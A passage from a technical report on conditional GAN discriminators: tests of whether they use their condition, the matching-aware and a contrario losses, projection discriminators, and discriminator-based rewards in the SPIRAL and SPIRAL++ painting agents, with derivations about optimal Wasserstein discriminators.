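The GAN had smaller errors than flow matching only for mixing, and only when trained on 100 examples. Flow matching kept improving as the data grew, whereas the GAN levelled off after about 10,000 examples, and with 100,000 its errors were four to six times as large as flow matching's. In a second test, Krüger and colleagues had each model produce 5,000 designs for each of 27 combinations of targets. When the target for vibration growth was 0.5, the flow model's designs averaged 0.496 with a standard deviation of 0.016, and the GAN's averaged 0.565 with a standard deviation of 0.074.

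The GAN learned to respond to the condition but not to meet it precisely, and more data did not remove the error. Unlike pix2pix, it was conditioned on six numbers rather than an image, and it had no L1 term. The absence of L1 makes the case more relevant to using a discriminator as a reward, because everything the generator learned about hitting its targets came from a conditional discriminator.

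### Where discriminators remain

Diffusion and flow models are slow because they run a large network many times for each picture. *Improving Image-to-Image Translation via a Rectified Flow Reformulation* (2026) lists interactive tools and video among the uses where this can require too much computation. pix2pix needs only one pass, and people still train it nearly unchanged. *A Conditional U-Net Pipeline with Pre- and Post-Processing* (2026), which turns aerial colour photographs into thermal images, includes a pix2pix model for comparison, with the original 70 × 70 patches and L1 weight of 100. *A Novel Conditional Adversarial Diffusion Model for High-Fidelity OCT-to-OCT Image Translation* (2026) combines the two approaches by putting diffusion modules inside an adversarially trained system for retinal scans.

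Discriminators are now used most actively to make diffusion models faster. Distillation starts from a large model that needs many steps and trains a student that needs only one or two. A one-step student has the grey-pixel problem again, because it has no later steps in which to narrow the possible pictures down to one, and a discriminator penalises the resulting blur. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial losses as widely used in this work. Its discriminator has a common design in which a frozen copy of the diffusion model extracts features and only small networks on top of it are trained. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) reports that adversarial training works better than self-consistency, the main alternative, especially with one step. *TReFT* applies adversarial training to flow models so that they translate images in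 one step.

The PatchGAN is also still in use. *OSOR* (2026) removes objects from photographs in one step and uses patch discriminators at four scales. Patches at the border of the removed object contain both original and generated pixels, so neither "real" nor "fake" is an accurate label. *OSOR* therefore bases each patch's training target on how much of the patch the edit covers.

In most of these systems the condition is a text prompt rather than a picture, and the discriminator may not need it much. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trained one-step text-to-image generators with only an adversarial loss, and their pictures had a better FID than those of the many-step models they started from. The paper also varied how the discriminator received the prompt and measured how well pictures matched prompts using CLIP, a separate network that compares images with text. The score was 0.320 when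 the discriminator didn't see the prompt, 0.322 when it saw a one-vector summary, and 0.331 when it could relate parts of the picture to individual words. The unconditional version did not collapse as the Cityscapes one had, probably because the generator began as a copy of a diffusion model that already followed prompts, so the discriminator only had to avoid destroying that ability.

Li and her coauthors found another problem in long training runs. Their discriminator receives features from a frozen image network through a random mixing of channels, which earlier designs draw once and then keep. With a fixed mixing, the generated pictures improved quickly and later got worse, but the discriminator still separated them from real pictures by about 5 units of log-odds. When the researchers replaced the mixing with a new random one, without retraining, this margin fell to about 0. The margin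 had depended on the particular mixing and did not reflect the drop in picture quality. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps prevented that drop.

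## Testing whether a discriminator uses its condition

A discriminator's score can measure fit to a target only if the score changes when the target changes. Showing the target to the discriminator makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. The Cityscapes experiments with pix2pix gave only indirect evidence that the discriminator uses the target, because they measured the generator's pictures. A direct test is to keep the picture, swap its target for a wrong one and check whether the score drops.

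### Real images with the wrong caption

Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, trained a conditional GAN to produce pictures of birds and flowers from one-sentence descriptions. They observed that the discriminator ignores the text at the start of training, because the first generated images look so implausible that it can reject them on appearance alone. The text helps it tell real pairs from fake ones only after the generator has learned to make plausible images.

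A fake pair can be wrong because the image is unrealistic or because a realistic image doesn't fit the caption, and the standard objective doesn't separate these errors. Reed and colleagues therefore added mismatched pairs, which are real images with the wrong caption, and trained the discriminator to score them as fake. Realism is no help with these pairs, so the discriminator has to compare image and text. With x for the right caption, x̃ for a wrong one and y for the real image, the discriminator maximises

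log D(x, y) + ½ [log(1 − D(x̃, y)) + log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))]

The factor of ½ gives the two kinds of fake combined the same weight as the real pairs. The generator still maximises log D(x, G(x, z)). Reed and colleagues call a discriminator trained this way "matching-aware".

The original evidence for the matching-aware loss is thin, consisting mostly of sample pictures. On birds, the standard and matching-aware versions both got some colours right, but neither produced birds that looked real. Realistic birds required also training the generator on blends of two captions. On flowers, even the standard version gave plausible pictures that fitted the text. However, *Inferring Semantic Layout for Hierarchical Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2018) reports that the matching-aware loss substantially improved text-conditional generation and stabilised training, and *Exploring Sparse MoE in GANs for Text-conditioned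 Image Synthesis* (2023) still uses it.

### The shuffling test

In *Are conditional GANs explicitly conditional?*, Boulahbal, Voicila and Comport (2021) tested the discriminator of a pix2pix model. They trained the model to turn Cityscapes label maps into street photographs, using the 2,975 training pairs and the original settings. After 20, 100 and 200 passes through the data, they froze the generator and trained the discriminator to convergence, which took one more pass. Then they shuffled the label maps among the 500 validation photographs and examined the discriminator's 900 scores for each picture, one per overlapping patch.

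The discriminator classified the real photographs paired with wrong label maps as real 99.9% of the time. Its scores for right and wrong label maps had nearly the same distribution. Boulahbal and colleagues also paired every photograph with a map that labelled the entire scene as road, and with another that labelled it all as car. The discriminator still classified the pairs as real. They found similar behaviour when they trained pix2pix to predict depth from photographs.

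They tried several ways of feeding in the label map, including separate networks for the two inputs and joining them early, late or at every layer. None of these discriminators passed the test. They also suspected pix2pix's batches, in which the same label map appears once with the real photograph and once with the generated one, so only the photograph differs. Separating the two pairs made no difference.

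The test could in principle be unfair because it uses a discriminator trained to convergence against a frozen generator, rather than the discriminator that the generator was trained with. However, Boulahbal and colleagues also tracked the discriminator's loss on shuffled pairs during ordinary training, and it stayed high throughout.

### Why the standard objective allows this

The formula for the optimal discriminator gives 0/0 for a pair that occurs neither in the data nor among the generator's outputs. Such a pair contributes nothing to the objective, so any score is equally good.

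Suppose two label maps, "car" and "empty road", are equally common, and each has one matching photograph. The table shows the best possible score for each pair of label map and photograph under three kinds of training.

| Label map and photograph | Generator always matches | Generator picks a photograph at random | Generator always matches, mismatched pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, car | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
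| Car, empty road | any | 0 | 0 |
| Empty road, car | any | 0 | 0 |
| Empty road, empty road | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the generator picks at random, half of its outputs don't match their condition, and the discriminator learns from them that mismatches are fake. When the generator always matches the condition, training contains no mismatched pairs, so the objective doesn't constrain their scores. Adding mismatched pairs with Reed and colleagues' weights constrains those scores whatever the generator does.

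In practice, generators also leave visible flaws. If every generated picture has a flaw and no real photograph does, a discriminator can tell them apart perfectly by detecting flaws and ignoring the label map. It will then score a real photograph as real with any label map, as happened in the shuffling test. The theory also explains why the repair failed, because keeping label maps apart within a batch doesn't create mismatched pairs.

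The discriminator in a classic conditional GAN can sometimes use the label map, since showing it the map raised pix2pix's accuracy on Cityscapes. Boulahbal and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that these GANs are unable to learn conditionality. The two results are probably compatible because the large improvement came in a run without L1 loss. The generator in that run had to learn the match from the discriminator, and its early mismatches served as training examples. The shuffling test used the full pix2pix, where L1 loss pulls every output towards the right photograph, so the discriminator may have seen few mismatches to learn from.

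### The a contrario loss

The remedy that Boulahbal and colleagues propose extends the idea of the matching-aware discriminator. Their discriminator maximises a sum of four averages:

E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))] + E[log(1 − D(x̃, y))] + E[log(1 − D(x̃, G(x)))]

The first two terms are the standard objective. The third lowers the scores of mismatched pairs, and the fourth does the same for generated outputs shown with a wrong condition, a case that Reed and colleagues left out. These last two terms are the "a contrario" loss. They apply only to the discriminator and need no new data, since shuffling the existing pairs supplies the wrong conditions.

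With this loss, the discriminator classified 91.9% of the shuffled real pairs correctly. Perfect accuracy may be impossible because the discriminator scores patches, and a patch of bare road fits many label maps. The third term seems to matter most. Without the fourth term, the discriminator still learned to use the condition and the generator's final results were similar, but equal weights on all four terms gave the fastest training and the best result.

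The generators also improved when Boulahbal and colleagues added the new terms to each system and left its other losses and settings unchanged. CC-FPSE is another label-to-photo system, and BigGAN generates an image for a class label. All figures except the depth error are percentages.

| Task and system | Measure | Standard | With a contrario loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to photo, pix2pixHD | Overlap (IoU) | 56.9 | 60.1 |
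| Labels to photo, SPADE | Overlap (IoU) | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Labels to photo, CC-FPSE | Overlap (IoU) | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| Class to image, BigGAN | Images of the right class | 86.5 | 92.0 |
| Photo to labels, pix2pix | Overlap (IoU) | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Photo to depth, pix2pix | Log error, lower is better | 0.352 | 0.304 |

The depth result is the most solid, since it averages six training runs and the gap is many times the variation between runs. Boulahbal's thesis, *On depth prediction for autonomous driving using self-supervised learning* (2023), reports that the standard version's depth maps looked like those of an indoor scene but sometimes showed a different room from the one in the photograph. On labelling, the standard version added cars that weren't there. The new loss reduced such errors, but its labelling score of 19.2 is still below the 21.0 of an ordinary segmentation network trained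 without a discriminator.

Picture quality mostly improved as well. FID fell from 66.7 to 60.1 for pix2pixHD and from 65.5 to 59.9 for SPADE, but rose from 52.4 to 53.5 for CC-FPSE.

### If the discriminator ignores the condition, why do the pictures fit?

Conditional GANs produce outputs that fit their inputs, and people still credit the discriminator for this. Krüger and colleagues, for instance, say in their 2026 benchmark that it judges whether a sample is consistent with the condition as well as realistic. One could reply to the shuffling test that the scores of shuffled pairs don't matter as long as the generator learns its task.

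This is a fairly good reply for image generation. Boulahbal and colleagues trained pix2pix on Cityscapes with and without their loss. After 163,000 updates, the overlap was 24.5 with the loss and 14.7 without it. After 595,000 updates, it was 28.3 and 26.4, compared with 29.6 for real photographs. The standard version nearly caught up but needed much longer. The L1 loss helped it, much as starting with a generator that already followed prompts helped ROAD.

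A discriminator that ignores its condition is a much bigger problem when it serves as a reward. Users of an image generator discard the discriminator after training, and the generator has learned from several sources to match its output to the condition, whereas an agent often has only the discriminator's score to learn from.

### Discriminators that build the comparison in

Instead of adding training pairs, one can change how the discriminator combines its inputs. Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, start from the optimal discriminator's log-odds, which they split into two parts:

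log [p_data(x|y) / p_gen(x|y)] + log [p_data(y) / p_gen(y)]

The second part concerns only how realistic the output is. The first concerns the condition, and p(x|y) is the probability that the condition was x given the output y. If a simple classifier on top of some features φ(y) can express both of these probabilities, the log-odds take the form

v_x · φ(y) + ψ(φ(y))

where v_x is a learned vector for condition x and ψ gives a single number for realism. The condition enters only through the inner product with the output's features, hence the name projection discriminator.

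Miyato and Koyama's projection discriminator improved the generator's images. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, it raised the Inception score to 29.7, from 21.1 with a discriminator that concatenated the class with its features. They also trained generators to enlarge 32 × 32 pictures to 128 × 128, using the small picture as the condition. A separate classifier recognised 35.2% of the pictures made with projection, 11.0% of those made with concatenation and 31.4% of those made by bicubic enlargement. The generator trained with concatenation made sharp pictures, but they were less faithful to their inputs than the bicubic ones.

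Yet these discriminators can fail a version of the shuffling test. In *A Multi-Class Hinge Loss for Conditional GANs*, Kavalerov, Czaja and Chellappa (2019) paired real ImageNet images with each of the 1,000 class labels in turn and had trained projection discriminators score each pair. The correct label scored highest about one time in 1,000, the rate expected by chance.

Miyato and Koyama's derivation suggests why. In it, v_x is the difference between two classifiers' weights for class x, one trained on real data and one on the generator's outputs. If generated dogs are as recognisable as real dogs, the weights cancel and v_x contains no information about what a dog looks like. The inner product measures how the relationship between image and condition differs between generated and real data, so it can approach zero once the generator does well.

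Kavalerov and colleagues then required the correct class to score higher than every other class by a margin. Doing this directly in the projection layer raised the Inception score from 47.8 to 169.7 within 5,000 steps, above the 156.4 of real photographs, but the generated images became far less varied. A separate classifier layer with the same kind of margin worked better, raising the score from 52.8 to 62.0 without reducing variety.

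Other designs make the discriminator predict the condition. *You Only Need Adversarial Supervision for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2020) replaces the discriminator with a segmentation network that assigns every pixel to a class or marks it as fake. The label map is the training target rather than an input, so the network can't ignore it. The system, OASIS, needs no feature loss from a pretrained network and, unlike pix2pix, produces visibly different pictures when the noise changes. Boulahbal and colleagues consider this discriminator strongly conditional by construction.

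ADC-GAN, which Bourou and colleagues describe in their survey, does something similar for whole images. Its classifier has a real and a generated version of each class. At the optimum, its score for "real and of class x" for an image y is p_data(x, y) / (p_data(y) + p_gen(y)). For a real image with the wrong class, the numerator is 0 and the denominator is not, so the score is 0 and no longer undefined.

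The loss in *ContraGAN* (Kang and Park, 2020) also compares images with each other, pulling together the features of images from the same class and pushing apart those from different classes. It improved FID by about 7% on two ImageNet datasets, though FID doesn't measure whether an image fits its label.

### Consequences for a reward

An agent that explores will eventually produce realistic outputs that match a target other than the one it was given. The standard objective does not constrain the scores of these mismatched pairs, and the discriminator from the shuffling test would score them as real.

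Co-training partly corrects this, as the table's random-generator column shows, but a frozen discriminator gets no such correction. Even with co-training, early outputs that miss the target usually look unrealistic too, so the discriminator can reject them without using the target, as Reed and colleagues observed. The problem should be smaller when the agent's outputs and the real examples come from the same camera or renderer, since the outputs then have fewer flaws that identify them as fake.

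Mismatched pairs address the problem directly, provided that the designer has paired data to shuffle. They also change what the score means late in training. *Generate the corresponding Image from Text Description using Modified GAN-CLS Algorithm* (2018) writes Reed and colleagues' objective as averages over distributions, and in that form the optimal discriminator follows as before. If wrong conditions are drawn at random, it is

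D* = p_data(y|x) / (p_data(y|x) + ½ p_gen(y|x) + ½ p_data(y))

If the generator already matches the data, the standard discriminator would give 0.5 to every output. A discriminator also trained on mismatched pairs would give 0.65 to an output ten times as common with this target as in general, 0.5 to one equally common, and 0.15 to one a tenth as common. Its score would therefore still rank outputs by how specific they are to the target.

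The drawback is a bias against generic outputs. If two outputs each have probability 0.5 for a target, but probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 over the whole dataset, the generator now produces them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at equilibrium. This is a defect in an image generator that should reproduce the data, but it may not matter for an agent that only has to reach its target.

Random shuffling mostly produces gross mismatches, such as a red bird with the caption for a white one. A discriminator can reject every shuffled pair and still be unable to separate a nearly right output from a right one, which an agent close to its goal needs the score to do. Pairs with only slightly wrong targets would be a harder test and probably better training data. They have to be chosen carefully, because a "wrong" caption may in fact fit the picture, and training on that pair lowers a score that should be high.

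Some evidence suggests that a discriminator can assess fit beyond its training pairs. Reed and colleagues' blended captions had no matching real images, so the generator depended on the discriminator to score pairs of a kind it had never seen as real, and the generated bird images improved. Still, the shuffling test takes little enough compute to run on any discriminator before an agent starts to learn from it. Kavalerov and colleagues' version is more useful for this purpose because it checks whether the right target outscores the wrong ones, and an agent learns from such differences in score rather than from whether a pair falls on the real or fake side of a threshold.

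## SPIRAL and the target image as a condition

SPIRAL is an agent that makes pictures by sending commands to a paint program or a 3D renderer. Its reward is a discriminator's score for the finished picture, and when it has a target image to copy, the discriminator also receives the target as input. Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) developed it at DeepMind and described it in *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*. They wanted to recover the commands behind an image, such as the pen strokes in a handwritten letter or the objects in a scene. Supervised learning would require a large set of images paired with their correct commands, which is rare, whereas SPIRAL needs only the images.

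Agents rewarded with the discriminator's score ended up with a smaller pixel error than agents rewarded on pixel error itself. This is the most surprising result, because pixel distance is already an optimal discriminator when there is a single target.

### Commands and reward

In the painting tasks, the renderer is libmypaint, an open-source brush library, and an episode lasts 20 steps. At each step, the policy takes the current canvas as input and selects eight discrete values: the stroke's end point, a control point that bends the stroke, the pressure, the brush size, three colour values, and whether to paint or only move the brush. Both points lie on a 32 × 32 grid. The network selects the values one at a time, so each can depend on the earlier ones.

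In the 3D tasks, the renderer uses the physics simulator MuJoCo. A command places a shape of a chosen type, size and colour on a 16 × 16 grid, changes the most recent shape, or does nothing.

Neither renderer supplies a gradient from pixels back to commands, so SPIRAL learns by policy gradient with a value network. The reward is zero for the first 19 steps and D(y) at the last step, where y is the finished picture.

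Ganin and colleagues found the original GAN objective hard to optimise for SPIRAL and switched to a Wasserstein discriminator with a gradient penalty, which seemed to work better when the generated pictures look nothing like the real ones. They also added a term that pulls the discriminator's average score towards 0, to fix its otherwise arbitrary zero point. A drifting zero point would presumably make the reward harder for the value network to predict, though it couldn't bias the agent towards longer or shorter episodes, because their length is fixed.

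### The training loop

Up to 64 actor processes run the policy in the renderer and record the episodes. A policy learner collects these episodes into batches of 64 and updates the policy. A separate discriminator learner trains on real images and on the actors' finished pictures.

The discriminator should get several updates for each update of the policy, but every new picture takes many calls to the renderer. Ganin and colleagues therefore put a replay buffer of 20 batches, or 1,280 pictures, between the actors and the discriminator learner. The discriminator learner samples from the buffer at random, so it can make more updates than the policy learner without waiting for new pictures. Some of the fakes it trains on therefore come from older versions of the policy. Ganin and colleagues report that this worked well in practice.

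SPIRAL was trained as 12 copies at once, each with 64 actors. The copies with the highest discriminator scores passed on their learning rates and exploration settings to the others. This assumes that scores from separately trained discriminators are comparable. Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019), who extended SPIRAL in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*, warn that they aren't, because each agent competes with its own discriminator.

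SPIRAL takes a lot of computation to train, even in a simpler form. The research group Dwango Media Village rebuilt it in 2019 with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and training it on classical Japanese characters took more than 20 days on 24 parallel processes. The results often varied greatly with the settings.

### The target shown twice

Without a target, SPIRAL learns to draw pictures that resemble a dataset as a whole. To make it copy a particular image, Ganin and colleagues give the target t to both the policy and the discriminator. The only correct output for t is t itself, so the real pair is (t, t), an identity pair. The fake pair is (t, y), the target with the agent's picture. The discriminator minimises

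−D(t, t) + E[D(t, y)] + gradient penalty

and the agent's reward is D(t, y). In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning to write programs that generate images*, Eslami, Kulkarni and Vinyals (2018) put it more simply: the discriminator has to tell whether an image is a copy of the target or the agent's work, and the agent earns more as this gets harder.

Identity pairs need no labels, and any image can serve as a target. But they don't force the discriminator to compare the two images in a pair. If the targets are photographs and the agent has only a brush, the discriminator could separate real from fake by detecting brush marks. Similarly, pix2pix's discriminator accepted real photographs regardless of the label map paired with them. SPIRAL has no mismatched pairs to prevent this.

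The best evidence that the comparison happens anyway is that the agent's copies of digits, characters and 3D scenes closely match their targets, even though the agent wasn't trained with a pixel loss. The comparison is probably most necessary for the 3D scenes. Their targets come from the same renderer that the agent uses, so a plausible but wrong scene has no visual flaws that would distinguish it from a real target.

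### Discriminator reward against pixel reward

Ganin and colleagues trained agents to copy target images from four datasets, all at 64 × 64 pixels. They compared the discriminator's score with a fixed reward that rose as the Euclidean distance between the finished picture and the target fell. They measured progress by that distance in both cases.

| Targets | Discriminator reward | Pixel-distance reward |
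|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | accurate copies, faster learning | slower, with a higher final error |
| Omniglot (characters from 50 alphabets) | convincing copies | could not be made to work |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | blurry but recognisable | better than random strokes, then stuck |
| MuJoCo scenes (up to 5 shapes) | near-perfect copies | failed |

Even on MNIST, agents trained with the pixel reward learned reasonable copies only when they also received auxiliary rewards. Ganin and colleagues also used auxiliary rewards when the agent drew digits without a target, with a small penalty for each new continuous line and another for leaving no visible strokes. Dwango Media Village's agent sometimes finished without drawing anything, even though its reward came from a discriminator, so they added a similar penalty.

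A "blind" version of the digit agent never saw the canvas while drawing. Its copies were somewhat worse than those of the agent that did, but still sensible, so the agent can plan a drawing without making corrections along the way. The Omniglot agent also copied line drawings unlike any in its training data, though slightly less well than Omniglot characters. Because it outputs strokes rather than pixels, its copies can be redrawn at a higher resolution or with another brush. Eslami and colleagues had a robot arm reproduce some on paper.

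On faces, the agent got the background colour, hair colour and position of the head right, and sometimes the shadows around the eyes and nose. The accurate colours may be partly due to an extra penalty for differences between the colour histograms of the picture and the target, which Ganin and colleagues say helped slightly but wasn't necessary.

The agent also wasted much of its short episode, because strokes from the second half tended to cover those from the first half completely. Ganin and colleagues suspect that a single reward at the end makes it hard to learn which strokes helped. If later paint covers a useless early stroke, that stroke doesn't lower the final score except by taking the place of a better one.

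The 3D task had no extra rewards. Each step has 589,824 possible combinations of settings, so 20 steps allow about 10¹¹⁵ command sequences. Many of these produce the same scene, but there are still too many to try them all. To show how hard the problem is, Ganin and colleagues ran Metropolis–Hastings, a standard random search, on 100 test scenes. It changes one object at a time and keeps or rejects the change based on how well the rendered scene fits the target. The search had not solved the task after thousands of evaluations, while the trained agent needed one pass per scene.

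This baseline is of limited use as a comparison because the search started afresh on every scene, whereas the agent had trained on a set of 50,000. The search also measured fit by squared pixel differences, so it may have failed for the same reason as the pixel-reward agents.

### Pixel distance as an optimal discriminator

The appendix to the SPIRAL paper shows why these results need explaining. Take one target t and an agent that produces pictures y at random from some distribution. The real distribution is a single point, t, so the only way to turn the agent's distribution into it is to move every picture to t. The Wasserstein distance is therefore

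W = E‖y − t‖

where ‖y − t‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two pictures, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

The discriminator D(y) = −‖y − t‖ respects the slope limit because, by the triangle inequality, its scores for two pictures never differ by more than the distance between them. It gives the target 0 and the agent's pictures −W on average. This gap of W is the largest any permitted discriminator can reach, so minus the pixel distance is optimal. With several targets, the same argument applies to each one separately, provided the slope limit applies only to the output, not the target.

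The appendix gives plus the distance as the solution, but the sign is wrong. It makes the paper's loss, which the discriminator minimises, +W instead of −W. That is the highest loss any permitted discriminator can have, and an agent with this reward would learn to move away from the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the correct sign in a one-dimensional example. With the real point at 0 and the generated point at some s > 0, an optimal discriminator is f(x) = −x, which is higher at the real point. The error doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

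If the discriminator reached this optimum, SPIRAL's reward would be the pixel-distance reward that did so badly in the experiments.

### Do other optimal discriminators guide the search better?

Ganin and colleagues point out that the negative pixel distance to the target is not the only optimal discriminator. It gives the same score to all pictures equally far from the target, even if some look much more like it. Another optimal discriminator might score these pictures differently and steer the agent towards the better ones. Their example is a linear function that rises along the line from the agent's current picture to the target.

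The following test of that argument is this report's own derivation and does not come from the paper. Suppose that the agent always produces the same picture g, at distance d from the target. An optimal discriminator must then satisfy D(t) − D(g) = d. A linear discriminator has the form D(y) = w · y + c, and the slope limit requires ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The difference w · (t − g) can reach d only if w has length 1 and the same direction as t − g:

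w = (t − g)/d

The linear discriminator is fully determined, and its gradient points straight at the target, as does the gradient of the negative pixel distance at g. Gulrajani and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an optimal discriminator has a gradient on the line between matched points, that gradient points from the generated point to the real one.

Next, take another picture y that is also at distance d from the target and lies at distance e from g. Expanding the squared distance from y to t gives

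d² = ‖(y − g) − (t − g)‖² = e² − 2(y − g) · (t − g) + d²

so (y − g) · (t − g) = e²/2. Dividing by d gives the change in score:

D(y) − D(g) = e²/(2d)

For d = 5 and e = 1, this is 0.1, while a step of the same length straight towards the target would gain 1. The score does vary among equally distant pictures, as Ganin and colleagues say, but by at most e²/(2d) within distance e of g. More importantly, the formula doesn't depend on the direction of the step, so a picture that resembles the target gains no more than one that doesn't. The linear discriminator therefore can't guide the search towards the better picture.

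The scores of equally distant pictures can differ more when the discriminator is curved. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) gives an example with a real point at 0 and a generated point at 1, where the function −max(x, 0) is optimal but has a kink at the real point. With a suitable kink or sharp bend near g, an optimal discriminator could score one of the equally distant pictures higher than another by as much as e.

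However, an optimal discriminator can differ from minus the pixel distance, beyond a constant, only on pictures that the agent never produces. The slope limit means that D(t) − D(y) ≤ ‖t − y‖ for every picture y. The average gap can equal W only if the two sides are equal for every picture that the agent produces with nonzero probability. All optimal discriminators therefore agree with minus the pixel distance on those pictures, apart from a constant. SPIRAL samples its commands from a policy that gives every command some probability, so in principle this covers every picture it could draw, and the reward is computed only on those pictures.

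The non-uniqueness argument therefore does not explain the results. If the discriminator's score is a better reward than pixel distance, it must be because the discriminator is not optimal.

### What an imperfect discriminator adds

Ganin and colleagues also mention this explanation. They write that in practice they don't optimise the exact Wasserstein objective or train the discriminator to convergence. They illustrate the difference with pictures of a single solid circle, one of which is the target. When a circle doesn't overlap the target circle, moving it a little leaves the pixel distance unchanged. They also trained a network to tell whether two such pictures match. Like the pixel distance, its output singled out the target's position, but it changed more smoothly with the circle's location.

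Pixel distance can work badly here. Suppose the target is a black disc of 100 pixels on a white page, with black counted as 1 and white as 0.

| Agent's picture | Pixels that differ | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| Disc with no overlap, anywhere | 200 | 14.1 |
| Disc overlapping by half | 100 | 10 |
| Blank page | 100 | 10 |
| Disc overlapping by 80% | 40 | 6.3 |

A disc in the wrong place scores worse than a blank page, and the agent has to cover more than half of the target before drawing scores better than leaving the page blank. An agent that begins with random strokes will therefore often learn to draw as little as possible. This may be why the pixel-reward agents on MNIST depended on auxiliary rewards.

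*Stylized Neural Painting* (2020) found the same flat region in a method that adjusts strokes by gradient descent. With a pixel loss, a stroke that didn't overlap its target failed to move towards it. The paper fixed this with a transport distance that measures how far paint would have to move across the canvas. SPIRAL's Wasserstein distance instead moves whole pictures through the space of pixel values and measures each move by pixel distance, so it has the same flat region.

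Trained Wasserstein discriminators are known to be far from optimal. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019) explain why in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* A network can only approximate the best function and the slope limit, it sees only samples, and its training may stop short of the optimum. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) measured the error in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They trained a discriminator with a gradient penalty on two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs for 300,000 updates. The true distance between the sets was 41.21, and the estimates were about a tenth of that. During GAN training, the discriminator typically gets at most ten updates between generator updates.

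Stanczuk and colleagues also tested a method that approximated the distance between batches very accurately. Its generator made blurry faces, while the generator with the inaccurate discriminator made realistic ones. They attribute this partly to pixel distance being a poor measure of visual similarity. SPIRAL fits this pattern well, since its discriminator would be least useful if it found the optimum.

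Korotin and colleagues built pairs of distributions, some from face images, for which the exact answer is known. None of the usual methods estimated the distance reliably. But on the face images, the gradient of the discriminator with the standard penalty pointed close to the right direction, with a cosine above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the same held for SPIRAL, the discriminator's gradient would still point roughly towards the target in pixel space. However, SPIRAL's agent never receives that gradient, only the scores, which these discriminators get wrong.

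The discriminator also keeps changing. Early on, it can reject the agent's pictures for gross errors, but as the agent corrects these, the discriminator has to rely on finer ones. Ganin and colleagues describe this as an automatic curriculum for the agent. This is plausible, but they didn't train an agent against a frozen discriminator, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of a changing reward from that of a smoother one.

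### SPIRAL++

Mellor and colleagues changed four parts of the system and called the result SPIRAL++. The first change, which bears directly on the argument about optimal discriminators, replaced the Wasserstein objective with the standard GAN loss and used spectral normalisation to limit the discriminator's slope. Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't enlarge the difference between two inputs. In a comparison on faces painted in 19 steps, the agent painted eyes, noses and mouths with the new discriminator that it had left out with the old one. The comparison rests on sample pictures, but it suggests that the success of SPIRAL's reward didn't depend on estimating a Wasserstein distance.

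The second change was to the identity pair. Mellor and colleagues noticed that the discriminator could separate real from fake perfectly by checking whether the two pictures are identical pixel for pixel. Every imperfect copy would then be fake, and the score might not reflect how close it was. Their "complement discriminator" blocks this shortcut by never showing the same part of the picture twice:

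- In a real pair, it sees one half of the target and the other half of the same target.
- In a fake pair, it sees one half of the target and the other half of the agent's picture.

The halves are left and right or top and bottom. The discriminator now has to judge whether two halves belong together, which it can't do by matching pixels.

The copies became less literal. With 20 strokes, the agent reproduced features such as a smile, sometimes by opening the mouth wider than in the photograph. Agents trained with a pixel reward or the original identity pairs had matched the photograph's pixels more closely. The reward also became less strict, because the discriminator never sees the target's version of the half it is judging. It can penalise a right half only for not suiting the left, even if that half differs from the target. That probably matters little for faces, which are nearly symmetrical,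 but it would matter more for SPIRAL's 3D scenes, where the left half gives little information about the shapes on the right.

The third change was to train ten agents against one shared discriminator. The ten agents produced enough new pictures to update the discriminator frequently, so Mellor and colleagues could remove the replay buffer. Agents in the same group sometimes developed different styles, one making line drawings and another using realistic shading.

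Finally, they rewarded each stroke for the change it made in the discriminator's score, a method the next section explains. Without this reward, agents wasted their early strokes and did useful work only in the last 15 to 60 steps, however long the episode was. One agent spent 156 of its 199 steps on bright strokes that it later painted over, then drew a rough face in the other 43. With the new reward, agents made use of episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

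The number of strokes had the greatest effect on style. Agents with about 20 strokes often drew a large circle for the head, dots for the eyes and single lines for the nose and mouth, although their only examples were photographs. Agents with hundreds of strokes produced fairly realistic portraits. Mellor and colleagues acknowledge that the results are mainly selected pictures. The results were also less reliable on ImageNet objects than on faces.

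These agents could never produce a convincing photograph, and the discriminator always distinguished their pictures from real ones with high confidence. The agents still learned, so its scores must still have ranked the fakes. Mellor and colleagues attribute this to the limit on the discriminator's slope. Contrary to the usual account of saturation, a discriminator that classifies every picture as fake with near certainty can still provide a useful reward, as long as its scores differ between better and worse fakes.

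Mellor and colleagues gave agents a black brush of variable opacity and colour photographs to imitate. The agents often painted recognisable faces, but each agent produced only slight variations on a single picture. An agent with the same brush and grey photographs produced varied faces.

The discriminator's score and pixel distance were related but not interchangeable. During training, agents that copied targets tended to have lower pixel error as their scores rose. But within a single painting, an agent with 200 strokes often made strokes that increased the pixel distance to the target.

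### Fixed rewards return

Some recent systems that recover drawing commands from images use reinforcement learning without a discriminator. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) fine-tunes a vision-language model on vector-graphics code, then rewards it for pixel accuracy, similarity of content and compact code. *IR4RL* (2026) also uses a fixed visual score and rewards changes in it as the drawing progresses.

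This is consistent with SPIRAL's results. A pretrained model's first attempt usually puts roughly the right shapes in roughly the right places, so pixel distance responds to small corrections and can reward them. SPIRAL began with random strokes, few of which would have overlapped the target enough to score better than a blank page.

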